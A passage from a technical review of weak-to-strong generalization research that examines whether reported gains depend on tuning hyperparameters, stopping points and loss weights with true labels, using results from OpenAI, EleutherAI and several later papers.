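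The theory predicts that methods that reduce agreement lose most from tuning on weak labels. That prediction concerns the loss weight α, which the team did not choose on weak labels in any of these runs, so this result does not contradict it. They had set α's maximum and warm-up while developing the method, when they were checking results against true labels. The confidence loss is less sensitive to the choice of checkpoint, but its sensitivity to tuning α on weak labels is unknown.

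### Mistakes that are easy or hard to copy

If late checkpoints are worse because they copy the supervisor, the shape of the curve should depend on how easily the student can learn the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues tested this with artificial supervisors.

The simplest experiment used linear classifiers trained on the internal activations of a medium-sized model as it read questions from SciQ, a set of science questions. The supervisor could use only some of the activations. The student could use all of them, so it could reproduce its supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra ones. The supervisors learned from 10,000 examples with true labels and then labelled another 13,000 for the students. The students hardly improved on their supervisors and agreed with them much more often than the supervisors were right.

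The team then replaced the supervisor's labels with true labels, flipped at random until they were as inaccurate as the supervisor's. The students became much more accurate than these labels. In a third version, the team randomly flipped some of the labels from a supervisor with 300 activations. The student filtered out the random mistakes but kept the systematic ones, recovering roughly the original supervisor's accuracy.

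The next experiment used ordinary finetuning on several language tasks. For each task the team built sets of labels with the same accuracy as the real weak labels but with the mistakes in different places:

- on random examples
- on the longest prompts
- on the shortest prompts
- on the examples where the strong ceiling was least confident
- on the examples where the ceiling was most confidently correct

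PGR varied widely between these sets, so a supervisor's accuracy alone is a poor predictor of how well its student will do. With labels from a real weak model, students often improved at first and then got worse as they learned the mistakes, though the confidence loss reduced this decline. The decline came much faster when the mistakes were on the longest prompts, a very easy rule to learn. When the mistakes were random, students often improved throughout training, as they do in the exactly solved model of Boncoraglio and Zdeborová when few enough labels are random.

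In the most extreme test, the team made the weak labels trivial to copy by adding a sentence to every prompt that stated the weak label as an opinion and then asked what the student thought. Average PGR was 0.002 ± 0.003 with plain training and 0.046 ± 0.108 with the confidence loss, compared with about 0.2 and 0.8 on the original tasks. The uncertainty for the confidence loss is wide because it still produced a real gain on a few tasks.

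Together these experiments suggest that the tuning gap is largest when the weak labels' mistakes are moderately hard for the student to learn. If the student can't learn the mistakes, its accuracy keeps rising and weak labels rank the checkpoints correctly. If it can learn them almost immediately, there may be hardly any gain at any checkpoint for bad tuning to lose. If it improves first and copies the mistakes later, the gain depends on when training stops. Nobody seems to have measured the tuning gap for each type of mistake, which would test this directly.

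It is also hard to say where future models would fall in this range. Burns and colleagues expect that models trained on large amounts of human writing will be very good at predicting what people say, and that they may copy human mistakes more easily than the 2023 student models copied the mistakes of small models. But the larger students copied such mistakes less. The 10-point figure could therefore be too high or too low for current models.

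The later paper *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used open models to test whether the similarity between a supervisor and its student, measured before weak-to-strong training, predicted the student's gain. It covered 12 pairs of models and 15 of OpenAI's language tasks. Li and Cai cite it as evidence that the gain depends on how much the two models' knowledge is complementary, as well as on the supervisor's accuracy. If similarity also predicted how early accuracy peaks, it could help developers decide how long to train, but that remains a guess.

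### Learning rates, epochs and loss weights

No later study appears to have trained the same weak-to-strong students and chosen their learning rates, numbers of epochs or loss weights both with true labels and with weak labels. Published studies generally use one rule for each choice. EleutherAI trained its students for up to three epochs and used ROC AUC on held-out weak labels to decide when to stop. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) describes a similar rule for a Qwen-7B student, based on accuracy on 1,200 held-out weak labels, probably too few to distinguish checkpoints that differ by only a point or two. In its text-generation experiments, *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* reused the settings chosen for the strong ceiling. These rules are all usable, or nearly so, without true labels for the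 weak-labelled task, but the tuning gap can't be calculated from experiments that each use only one rule.

Burns and colleagues also tried several ways to keep the student from fitting the weak labels too closely, and the results hint at how much other settings matter. Stronger weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to discourage overfitting, made no significant difference. Neither did low-rank adaptation, which restricts how much of the model can change, across a range of ranks. Adding random noise to the weak labels made students imitate their supervisors less, especially early in training, but did not make them more accurate in the end. Choosing a setting with true labels can't help much if no value of that setting helps much. However, the team warns that these trials were preliminary and that better tuning might have changed the outcome.

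EleutherAI trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on the strong model's activations with weak labels and varied their settings. One type of probe predicts from the k most similar examples. As k rose above 50, its accuracy steadily fell on most datasets but kept improving on some, so choosing k separately for each dataset with true labels would have helped on some of them. EleutherAI found no combination of settings that was obviously better overall than the ones it used. These results come from probes, which mostly performed worse than finetuned students, and EleutherAI did not report which settings it would have chosen using weak labels.

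*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of ordinary finetuning, has much of the design that weak-to-strong research lacks. It compares rules for choosing a checkpoint from the same completed run and gives each rule the same number of validation examples. One rule uses the true answers to pick the most accurate checkpoint. Another uses only the questions and picks the checkpoint that agrees most often with the majority answer across checkpoints. This second rule could choose a poor checkpoint when the model is trained on weak labels. If accuracy peaks early in a run, most of the checkpoints come from after the peak, and their majority answers will include mistakes copied from the supervisor.

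A similar experiment on learning rates would take fairly little compute. Researchers could train each student at four rates, choose one rate using held-out weak labels and another using held-out true labels, and compare the two resulting models on fresh test data. They would only need to add a validation set with true labels to EleutherAI's four data splits. They could also use checkpoints from the same runs to compare training lengths.

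### Choosing training data with true answers

Researchers can also use true labels to choose which examples the student learns from. In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) compared filters with and without true answers on mathematics problems. Their strong model was Llama2-70b, and their supervisors were three smaller models. Each supervisor wrote a solution to each training problem, and the strong model wrote its own after seeing four of that supervisor's solutions as examples. The label-free filter kept a problem only if the two final answers matched. The other filter kept every solution whose final answer was correct. Yang and colleagues included it only for analysis, since it requires an answer key.

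The table shows test accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, after finetuning the strong model on either the supervisor's solutions or its own. The last column converts the true-answer filter's advantage to PGR, using a ceiling of about 72%. This ceiling follows from the PGRs Yang and colleagues report.

| Supervisor | Solutions | No filter (%) | Matching answers (%) | True answers (%) | Advantage of true answers (points) | Advantage in PGR |
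|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | supervisor's | 42.38 | 53.68 | 54.21 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Llama2-7b | strong model's | 59.14 | 61.71 | 64.29 | 2.58 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-2b | supervisor's | 29.04 | 42.91 | 46.40 | 3.49 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-2b | strong model's | 58.61 | 59.21 | 63.86 | 4.65 | 0.10 |
| Mistral-7b | supervisor's | 61.33 | 65.96 | 67.55 | 1.59 | 0.13 |
| Mistral-7b | strong model's | 62.32 | 65.43 | 66.64 | 1.21 | 0.10 |

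Yang and colleagues describe their method as only slightly behind the true-answer filter. This is accurate for the supervisor's solutions with Llama2-7b, where matching answers gave 96% of the benefit of filtering, but with Gemma-2b and the strong model's own solutions it gave only 11%. The test set has 1,319 problems, so a difference of a point or so could easily be chance, but all six differences favour true answers. The advantage in PGR is as large as 0.13 because Mistral-7b is only about 12 points below the ceiling, so a small difference in accuracy is a larger share of the gap.

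The label-free filter did worse on MATH, a set of competition problems. With Gemma-2b as the supervisor, accuracy was 10.0% without a filter, 11.0% when filtering by matching answers and 15.6% when filtering by true answers. With Mistral-7b, the figures were 14.4%, 12.4% and 16.6%, so the label-free filter was worse than no filter. The test set has only 500 problems. The true-answer filter also kept about 45% more training examples, which may explain part of its advantage.

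The filters differ in how often the solutions they keep are correct. Of the solutions with matching answers, 88% to 92% were correct on GSM8K, but only 46% were correct on MATH when Llama2-7b was the supervisor. More recent methods try to judge weak labels in other ways; for example, *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a network that learns from a model's internal activations which weak labels to trust.

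This is data selection, and it gives only indirect evidence about hyperparameter tuning because a filter changes what the student learns, whereas tuning chooses among trained students. The true answers here also belong to the training problems, so the filter cannot pick a lucky test score, as OpenAI's true-label stopping rule can. Matching answers are also much better evidence that an answer is correct in open-ended mathematics than in the yes-or-no tasks of the OpenAI comparison, because two models that both get a word problem wrong will often give different numbers, while two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match.

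## Experiments run at fixed or transferred settings

If weak-to-strong gains came mainly from tuning on true labels, they should shrink in experiments with fixed or transferred settings. The largest such experiment is in the original OpenAI study. Burns and colleagues chose settings on smaller models and 8 of the 22 language tasks, then applied them to GPT-4 and the other 14 tasks. They used weak labels to decide when to stop training.

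### Transfer to GPT-4 and to new tasks

The widest capability gap in the study was between the smallest supervisor and GPT-4. For that pair, median PGR was about 25% with plain training and nearly 80% with the auxiliary confidence loss. At large gaps, using true labels to decide when to stop training raises PGR with the confidence loss by only about 5 points, so the result hardly depends on choosing the stopping point well.

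The confidence loss helps less for other pairs. Burns and colleagues say in their introduction that plain training typically recovers about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervises GPT-4, which would make the confidence loss's lead about 30 points instead of 55. With small students, the loss did slightly worse than plain training. It also helped little or hurt on some tasks where larger models do worse even when trained on true labels.

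The 80% is a median over all 22 tasks, including the 8 that the team used for tuning. At least 11 tasks must therefore have reached roughly that level, but up to 8 of those could be tuning tasks, so the median guarantees a high PGR on only 3 of the 14 new ones. The real number is probably much higher, since the loss greatly improved results on most tasks, but the team gives no separate median for the 14. The team may also have used some of the 14 earlier in the project, since Burns and colleagues say in a footnote that they held out "about half" of the tasks throughout, which is closer to 11 than to 14.

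A bigger doubt concerns α, the weight on the student's own predictions. Its maximum was 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others, and Burns and colleagues don't explain either value. If they tuned α only on smaller models, as they did their other settings, they must have extrapolated to the largest ones, perhaps because larger students seemed to benefit from a higher weight. A developer without true labels for the target task could do the same. But if they tried both values on GPT-4 and kept the better one, the 80% includes some oracle tuning. Their released code uses 0.5 for every model size, and they don't report GPT-4's result with that value.

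The team also used true labels to find out which method suited which kind of task. Their best results came from the confidence loss on language tasks, generative finetuning on reward modelling and bootstrapping on chess. Bootstrapping trains a chain of increasingly large models, each on labels from the one before. With two intermediate sizes, it improved PGR on chess, especially for the largest students. In preliminary trials it helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. A developer with a new kind of task and no true labels wouldn't know which method to use, and the wrong choice could easily lower PGR more than a poor learning rate would.

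### A replication with open models

EleutherAI used the same settings on every dataset. Qwen1.5 0.5B supervised Llama 3 8B, and both models were trained with low-rank adaptation for three epochs in batches of 32. The learning rate was 0.0005 for the supervisor and 0.00008 for the student, and α was 0.5. Only the stopping point varied, and the team chose it using held-out weak labels. The team doesn't say where the fixed values came from, so true labels may have influenced them.

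The 25 datasets were OpenAI's 22, a second version of SciQ and two others. PGR was positive on all 21 datasets that had a gap to recover. If students were equally likely to score above or below their supervisors, the chance of a positive PGR on all 21 would be about one in two million, so the basic effect holds at fixed settings.

The evidence for the confidence loss is weaker. It beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but one-sided tests gave p = .135 (paired t-test) and p = .079 (Wilcoxon signed-rank). A sign test, which ignores the size of the differences, would give about .013. It is more favourable because the confidence loss did worse on the other five datasets by more than its typical winning margin. Working back from the Wilcoxon result, those five differences had an average rank of about 15, where 21 is the largest. An experimenter with true labels could switch the confidence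 loss off on those five datasets, which a developer using one α everywhere can't do, though some of the apparent benefit would be luck.

EleutherAI tried two other losses. The entropy loss uses the student's actual probability instead of its hardened prediction, which effectively penalizes uncertainty. The confidence-window loss trains only on examples where the student's confidence is below the median confidence of the weak labels. Neither was convincingly better than plain training. Burns and colleagues had also found that an entropy penalty generally did worse than their confidence loss in finetuning, although it had helped in early probe experiments.

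EleutherAI also used the student to relabel its own training data, then trained a fresh copy on the new labels. Two rounds of this did not consistently improve results.

EleutherAI used its probes to predict answers directly, to relabel the training data, and to remove the 10% of examples where the probe disagreed most with the weak label. All three methods worked poorly compared with ordinary weak-to-strong training. When EleutherAI varied the probes' settings, logistic regression did best with a regularization penalty of about 0.01, and the middle layers seemed slightly better than the others. EleutherAI was already using that penalty and the middle layers, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the poor results.

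*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reused EleutherAI's code, learning rates and confidence loss on 12 new pairs of models. The supervisors had 1 to 3 billion parameters and the students 7 to 9 billion. Over 15 tasks, average accuracy was 79.2% for the supervisors, 82.5% for the students and 86.3% for the ceilings, which gives a PGR of about 0.46. The paper has no runs with plain training, so it is unknown how much the confidence loss contributed.

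That figure is probably somewhat too high because the researchers used true-label scores to decide which models and tasks to include, although they had fixed the hyperparameters in advance. They dropped several weak supervisors because some of those supervisors' students became less accurate after weak-to-strong training. They also dropped HellaSwag, where accuracies were often below 60%.

The researchers say they trained for three epochs because that was enough for training and validation loss to stabilize. This is a sensible rule in ordinary finetuning, but with weak labels, a stable loss can also mean that the student has finished learning its supervisor's mistakes.

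### Smaller weights on the student's own view

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) fixed α at a lower value, 0.2, in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*. They trained GPT-2 models to judge which of two chatbot replies was more harmless, using 4,000 weak labels, a learning rate of 0.00001, one epoch and three random seeds. The confidence loss improved accuracy slightly.

Yao and colleagues chose this value without a search, to limit the instability that the extra term can cause within batches of only 16 examples. The concern is reasonable if the threshold makes half of each batch count as "yes", as in OpenAI's version. A random batch of 16 from a balanced dataset often has as few as 6 or as many as 10 true "yes" answers, so the rule would give even a perfect student a few wrong targets.

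*Generalizing Trust* (Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether fairness and robustness carry over from a weak supervisor to Pythia students with 410 million or 1 billion parameters. Results tended to get worse as the maximum α rose from 0 to 1, so the team used values between 0.1 and 0.3. Although this choice was based on results rather than a fixed default, the paper provides some of the little evidence on how α affects small models.

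When α is 0.5 or more, the supervisor can never pull the blended target over to its own side. At lower values it can, but only if its confidence in the opposite answer exceeds

$$\frac{0.5}{1-\alpha}$$

| Study | Students | Maximum α | Reason given | Confidence the supervisor needs to prevail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | largest | 0.75 | none | can't prevail |
| Burns and colleagues | all others | 0.5 | none | can't prevail |
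| EleutherAI | Llama 3 8B | 0.5 | none | can't prevail |
| Yao and colleagues | GPT-2 family | 0.2 | small batches | 62.5% |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | Pythia 410M and 1B | 0.1 to 0.3 | higher values did worse | 56% to 71% |

At α = 0.2, the student's prediction overrides the supervisor's only where the supervisor's is close to evenly split, so a small effect is unsurprising. Studies that use the auxiliary confidence loss can therefore be testing quite different interventions, depending on α. A value of 0.5 seems to be the convention, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* calls it the usual value, but *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) tuned the loss over a grid.

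Yao and colleagues mainly propose reverse losses, which have no weight to choose. Ordinary cross-entropy penalizes the student for giving a low probability to any answer that has a meaningful probability under the supervisor. The reverse losses swap the roles of student and supervisor, so they mainly penalize the student for favoring answers to which the supervisor gives a low probability. Reverse cross-entropy also penalizes the student's uncertainty, so it rewards confidence much as the auxiliary loss does, but with a weight that the formula fixes.

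With GPT-2 models, reverse KL divergence (KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ) beat the ordinary version in all 12 comparisons, and reverse cross-entropy matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10 of 12. The advantage was weaker with Pythia models, where reverse losses did better in 7 of 12 settings. Reverse losses add no new hyperparameter, which makes them easier to use without true labels. However, all the losses were tested at the same learning rate, which may have suited some better than others because they produce updates of different sizes.

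### Why the confidence loss helps less in smaller studies

EleutherAI attributes its weak result mainly to the size of its models. It estimated where these models would fall on OpenAI's plot by assuming that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters and that training compute grows with the square of model size. On those assumptions, Llama 3 8B used about 250 times as much compute as its supervisor, whereas OpenAI's most unequal pair differed by a factor of about ten million. The confidence loss has little effect in the part of OpenAI's plot where EleutherAI's models would fall.

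The estimate is crude because many recent small models train on far more text than this rule assumes, so Llama 3 8B may be closer to GPT-4 than EleutherAI's estimate implies. Even so, model scale is the explanation that best fits the evidence. The confidence loss slightly hurt OpenAI's small students and made only a slight difference to GPT-2 models. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, the reported averages imply that students corrected roughly 40% of their supervisors' mistakes. In the few OpenAI settings where the loss worked best, students corrected more than half.

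A poorly chosen α can't easily explain the difference between the two teams. OpenAI also used a maximum α of 0.5 for every student except the largest, so the two teams used the same maximum at comparable sizes, and both saw little effect. The Pythia results suggest a lower value might have helped a little, but the method becomes plain training as α approaches zero. No α reported for small models produces a gain comparable to the one with GPT-4.

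α matters more for the largest students. OpenAI raised α and model size together, so its published results can't show how much of the 55-point improvement would remain at 0.5. Training GPT-4 once more at 0.5 would have shown this. If most of the improvement would remain, a developer could use the conventional value and lose little; otherwise, it matters a great deal how 0.75 was chosen.

EleutherAI's use of ROC AUC could also hide part of the benefit. AUC depends only on ranking, so a student that gives every true "yes" a probability of 0.9 and every true "no" a probability of 0.6 has a perfect AUC but only 50% accuracy on a balanced test. The confidence loss pushes about half of the predictions toward "yes" and half toward "no", which could raise such a student's accuracy without changing its AUC. But Yao and colleagues measured accuracy and also found only a slight gain, so the metric is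 probably a minor factor. EleutherAI could check this by computing accuracy from its existing predictions.

EleutherAI's one-sided p-value of .135 across 21 datasets means that the average improvement was about 1.1 standard errors. The 95% interval therefore runs from slightly harmful to nearly three times the observed average, which is a good reason to doubt that the loss helps at all at this scale. But chance is a poor explanation for the difference from GPT-4, because EleutherAI describes the observed effect as small, and even three times as much would probably be far below OpenAI's 55 points.

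The stopping rule may also have weakened the method, since choosing checkpoints by weak labels favours those that agree with the supervisor, perhaps from before α has had much effect. This reduced performance only slightly in OpenAI's large-gap runs, but nobody has reported the size of the loss for a pair like EleutherAI's.

### From a fixed-settings score to a tuning gap

Measuring the tuning gap requires one score with tuning on true labels and one without, and a study with fixed settings reports only the second. A low PGR could mean that the method is poor or that the settings don't suit it. If PGR is high, the method produced a gain without tuning on true labels, but such tuning might have increased it. Subtracting EleutherAI's PGR from OpenAI's would not measure the gap, because the models, metrics and ceilings all differ.

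A single PGR at fixed settings limits how large the tuning gap can be, and a high PGR limits it much more tightly than a moderate one. If the oracle can choose the fixed settings as well as others, it selects on the reported test set, and no student beats the ceiling, then the gap is at least 0 and at most 1 minus that PGR. For GPT-4 with the smallest supervisor, the gap is at most slightly more than 20 points with the confidence loss, if its α was in fact a transferred setting, and at most 75 points with plain training. The average PGR of 0.46 in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* allows a gap of up to 54 points, which is too wide a range to be useful.

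EleutherAI could use its existing runs to measure how much the gains shrink when an experimenter chooses whether to use the confidence loss without ground-truth labels. For each dataset, it has one student trained with the loss and one without. It could choose between them once by their scores on held-out weak labels and once by their scores on half of the test set, then compare the chosen students on the other half. This would need no new training and would directly test whether selecting by weak labels would lead an experimenter to switch the confidence loss off where it helps.

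## Papers that report the best of several settings

If researchers try several settings and report only the best score, a developer without true labels can't count on matching it, because that would require always choosing the best setting. The method may also look better than it is beside a baseline tested with fewer settings, since each extra setting is another chance of a lucky score. Recent weak-to-strong papers differ in how the researchers chose their settings and in whether they searched equally hard for the baseline.

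*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues) tries several settings for three of the five losses it compares and reports the best result for each. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) uses a grid search, which trains a student at every combination of a few values for each setting. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li) keeps its settings fixed. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi) uses true labels to decide how much training data to keep. The tuning in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) is for a formula that predicts how well a student will do, not for a training method.

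| Paper | Settings tuned | Labels used to choose | Equal search for the baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | weights and warm-up of three losses | not stated; probably true test labels (an inference) | no: plain and reverse cross-entropy had one setting each |
| Jeon and colleagues | learning rates, epochs, length of the first training phase | held-out validation data; weak or true not stated | same procedure, but the baselines have fewer settings |
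| *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | none reported; four values fixed throughout | not stated how the values were chosen | no search reported; OpenAI's default settings |
| *Trust Functions*, amount of data kept | number of weak labels | true labels of the target training set; a fixed number in chess | yes, same number for every method |
| *Trust Functions*, filter | size and training settings of the filtering network | not stated | the simpler filters have no such settings |
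| *Trust Functions*, chess answers | best of three ways to sample a move | true labels; apparently the test puzzles (an inference) | yes |
| *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | four constants, tuned in one of three experiments | students' measured performance (an inference) | not stated |

### The best of six, five and four settings

The five losses that Xu and colleagues compared are different ways to train a student on the same weak labels. Plain and reverse cross-entropy have no weights to set. The other three do:

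- The auxiliary confidence loss had six settings, from two maximum weights (0.5 and 0.75) and three warm-up lengths (20%, 50% and 100% of training).
- Symmetric cross-entropy adds the plain and reverse losses together. It had five pairs of weights.
- Confidence-adaptive cross-entropy, the team's own proposal, uses the reverse loss where the supervisor is least confident and the plain loss elsewhere. It had four settings, which applied the reverse loss to 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of examples.

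Mixing the two losses makes sense because plain cross-entropy teaches the student to match the supervisor's confidence, while reverse cross-entropy teaches it to be fully confident in whichever answer the supervisor favours, even if only slightly. Xu and colleagues tested this by shrinking every weak label toward 0.5 without changing which answer it favoured. Students trained with reverse cross-entropy stayed accurate even when a label of 0.9 became 0.5004, but the accuracy of students trained with plain cross-entropy fell rapidly.

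The team divided each dataset into three parts, one to train the supervisor, one to train the student and one for the final test. They don't mention a validation set, so they probably picked the best settings by test accuracy, though they might have held back some weak labels without saying so. They also don't say whether they picked a separate setting for each pair of models or one for all pairs. With a single shared setting, luck would inflate the reported results much less.

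The next table shows how far the two mixed losses beat plain cross-entropy on CAI-Harmless and HH-RLHF, two datasets of human or AI preferences between chatbot replies, each with 4,000 test examples. The last column estimates how much chance would inflate the best result from five equally good settings if their errors were independent. For the best of four, the estimate is about a tenth lower.

| Dataset | Supervisor and student | Plain (%) | Adaptive, best of 4 (points gained) | Symmetric, best of 5 (points gained) | Expected luck, best of 5 (points) |
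|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI-Harmless | GPT-2, GPT-2 Medium | 93.05 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| CAI-Harmless | GPT-2, GPT-2 Large | 93.88 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| CAI-Harmless | GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large | 95.47 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| CAI-Harmless | Qwen-1.8B, Qwen-7B | 96.45 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| CAI-Harmless | Qwen-1.8B, Qwen-14B | 96.03 | 0.05 | −0.33 | 0.36 |
| CAI-Harmless | Qwen-7B, Qwen-14B | 96.48 | 0.10 | −0.35 | 0.34 |
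| HH-RLHF | GPT-2, GPT-2 Medium | 66.15 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| HH-RLHF | GPT-2, GPT-2 Large | 67.69 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.86 |
| HH-RLHF | GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large | 67.93 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| HH-RLHF | Qwen-1.8B, Qwen-7B | 68.45 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| HH-RLHF | Qwen-1.8B, Qwen-14B | 66.03 | 3.17 | 2.62 | 0.87 |
| HH-RLHF | Qwen-7B, Qwen-14B | 67.90 | 1.88 | 2.95 | 0.86 |

The standard error of one accuracy score is about 0.74 points at 68% and 0.31 points at 96%. When Qwen-7B supervises Qwen-14B on CAI-Harmless, the adaptive loss raises accuracy from 96.48% to 96.58%. Luck alone would make the best of four settings look about 0.30 points better than it is, so this 0.10-point gain is within selection noise. For the same pair on HH-RLHF, symmetric cross-entropy raises accuracy from 67.90% to 70.85%, a gain of 2.95 points, of which luck would typically explain no more than 0.86.

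These are upper estimates of the gain expected from luck, because they treat the students' errors as independent even though the students answer the same test questions. If their errors had a correlation of 0.75, the expected gain from luck would be half as large. Three of the adaptive loss's 12 gains are larger than luck would be expected to produce with independent errors, and six are larger than it would be expected to produce with a correlation of 0.75.

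The three clearest gains come from GPT-2 supervising GPT-2 Large on CAI-Harmless and from the two Qwen-14B students on HH-RLHF. Reverse cross-entropy, which involved no hyperparameter search, also beat plain cross-entropy in all three cases, by 0.67, 1.42 and 1.23 points. A developer could therefore have gotten a good part of the improvement without choosing any weights.

But reverse cross-entropy isn't a safe default. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 student supervised by AlexNet reached only 44.67% with it, compared with 61.70% with plain training. A developer could probably detect a drop that large by measuring agreement with held-out weak labels, and so avoid it. The smaller differences on the preference data would be harder to detect.

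### What the best results leave out

Xu and colleagues conclude that one of the two mixed losses consistently beats the other three losses. On the preference data, a mixed loss has the highest accuracy in 11 of the 12 comparisons and ties for it in the other. However, the mixed losses had nine settings between them, while plain and reverse cross-entropy had two. If those 11 settings were equally good and the confidence loss's six were worse, a mixed loss would still come first in about 82% of comparisons and would have about an 11% chance of winning all 11 that weren't tied. The number of wins is therefore weak evidence that the mixed losses are better, and the two large gains on HH-RLHF are stronger evidence.

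Xu and colleagues say they used at least three random seeds, but their Qwen results look like single runs or medians. With 4,000 test examples, the accuracy of a single run is always a multiple of 0.025 percentage points. All 30 Qwen accuracies on the preference data fit this pattern after rounding, whereas only about half would if they were averages of three runs. Many of the GPT-2 accuracies don't fit it. If so, the largest gains come from the Qwen results, which are the least protected against a lucky seed.

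The confidence loss had the most settings, yet its best result was below plain cross-entropy for five of the six pairs on CAI-Harmless. It may have been at a disadvantage because, in the formula that Xu and colleagues give, the weight on the weak labels rises from zero, so the student would start by learning only from its own predictions. In the original OpenAI version, the weight on the student's own predictions rises from zero. Xu and colleagues' formula may just contain a notation error, which could be checked against the team's public code.

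Even with luck subtracted, the reported gains would not show what a developer could expect, because some settings may really suit one dataset better than another, and a developer without true labels would miss part of that benefit. The average result over all the settings would be a more realistic estimate, but the team reports only the best. They also say that the mixed losses are more robust and easier to tune than the confidence loss. Whether that is true depends on how far the other settings fall below the best, which their tables don't show. The tables also omit the accuracies of the supervisors and ceilings, so readers can't convert the gains to PGR.

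Xue and colleagues handled a similar problem more openly. In one experiment, they tuned their formula separately for each dataset and reported the best result, but they also varied the constants and plotted the results. The correlation between the formula and students' performance was around 0.6 in the worst case on all three datasets. Readers can use this worst-case number without knowing how the team found the best constants.

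### A grid search on separate data

Jeon and colleagues studied supervisors trained on one kind of data and then used to label another, such as photographs from unfamiliar camera traps or tissue images from other hospitals. Plain weak-to-strong training often failed here. The student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19 types of distortion the team applied to ImageNet pictures.

The RAVEN method uses several weak supervisors and learns how much weight to give each one while it trains the student. It first trains the student on examples where all the supervisors agree, weighting the supervisors equally, and then on the full dataset with adjustable weights. This adds two settings, the learning rate for the weights and the length of the first phase.

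For image tasks, the grid has four learning rates for the student, four for the weights, three lengths for the opening phase and four epoch counts, or 192 combinations. The team also tuned the baselines. Plain training has only the student's learning rate and the number of epochs, so the same ranges would give it 16 combinations. On validation data, the best of 192 equally good settings would look about 2.7 standard errors too good if the errors were independent. But the team used 70% of the new data for training, 10% for tuning and a separate 20% for testing, so this luck doesn't inflate the test scores.

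The RAVEN paper selects settings by validation loss but doesn't specify whether the validation labels were weak or true. If they were true, its results come from oracle tuning with a clean test set. If they were weak, a developer without ground-truth labels could have made the same choices.

The labels were probably not RAVEN's own weighted mixture of weak labels, because that mixture changes with the supervisors' weights. A setting could lower its loss by giving more weight to a supervisor that the student already agrees with. Jeon and colleagues describe this shortcut as a danger in training and designed the opening phase to prevent it. A fair comparison between settings would need fixed labels, such as true labels or a simple average of the supervisors' predictions.

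The distinction matters because these supervisors are often wrong. They are 67% accurate on Camelyon17, a yes-or-no task about tumour tissue. At that accuracy, weak labels can rank two settings in the wrong order even if the settings' effects differ only about twice as much on the examples the supervisor gets wrong as on the rest.

On some tasks, RAVEN's advantage over plain training is too large to be chance. On iWildCam, where the model identifies animals, average accuracy over ten runs was 46.8% with plain training, 49.4% with an equal average of three supervisors and 52.8% with RAVEN. RAVEN leads plain training by about 4.5 standard errors and equal averaging by about two. Both estimates are rough because some runs shared supervisors.

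Even a small loss of accuracy from worse tuning could matter on the text tasks. When Qwen2.5-0.5B supervised Qwen2.5-7B on unfamiliar Amazon reviewers, RAVEN raised accuracy from 67.69% to 70.15% and PGR from 0.30 to 0.86. The supervisor and ceiling are 4.4 points apart, so each point of accuracy that RAVEN lost by tuning on weak labels would lower its PGR by about 0.23.

Jeon and colleagues also searched over settings for the baselines, so their results are a useful check on the confidence loss. They and Xu and colleagues both used AlexNet to supervise the same vision transformer on ImageNet, and in both studies the confidence loss beat plain training by 1.4 points. A lucky choice of settings in either study is therefore unlikely to explain the gain. On Amazon reviews, however, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain training in all five of Jeon and colleagues' comparisons, by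 0.15 to 0.57 points.

An equal search doesn't guarantee a strong baseline. Jeon and colleagues wrote their own version of the Bayesian method for combining supervisors, and its PGR fell as low as −2.6 on Amazon reviews. A result that bad may be due more to their version than to the method's settings.

### True labels from another task

Lang and colleagues train without true labels from the target task, but they do use true labels from ARC, a set of science questions. They use these labels to train a classifier that predicts whether the strong model can answer a question correctly. When the classifier is confident that it can, they train the strong model on its own answer. Otherwise, they train it on the weak label, blended with the labels of similar questions.

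The method has four main settings, including a confidence threshold of 0.8 for trusting the student. Lang and colleagues used the same four values in all their experiments. Using the same values on several tasks limits how much they could be tuned to any one task, but the team doesn't say whether earlier results on those tasks influenced the values.

The choice of ARC as the classifier's training dataset is also a setting. With Qwen-1.8B supervising Qwen-14B, the method was 83.39% accurate on BoolQ, just ahead of the best baseline at 83.33%. Training the classifier on each of two other datasets instead gave 83.20% and 82.99%, so that narrow lead depends on using ARC. All three versions clearly beat plain training, at 80.85%, so the claim that the method improves on it depends much less on the choice of dataset.

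The method's classifier used ARC's true labels, which the baselines did not have. Removing the classifier lowered accuracy by 0.74 points on SciQ, 1.11 on BoolQ and 2.49 on CosmosQA. These drops are about 30%, 44% and all of the method's gain over plain training. A developer could reasonably use true labels from tasks that people can check, but a fair test of the method would give the baselines the same labels.

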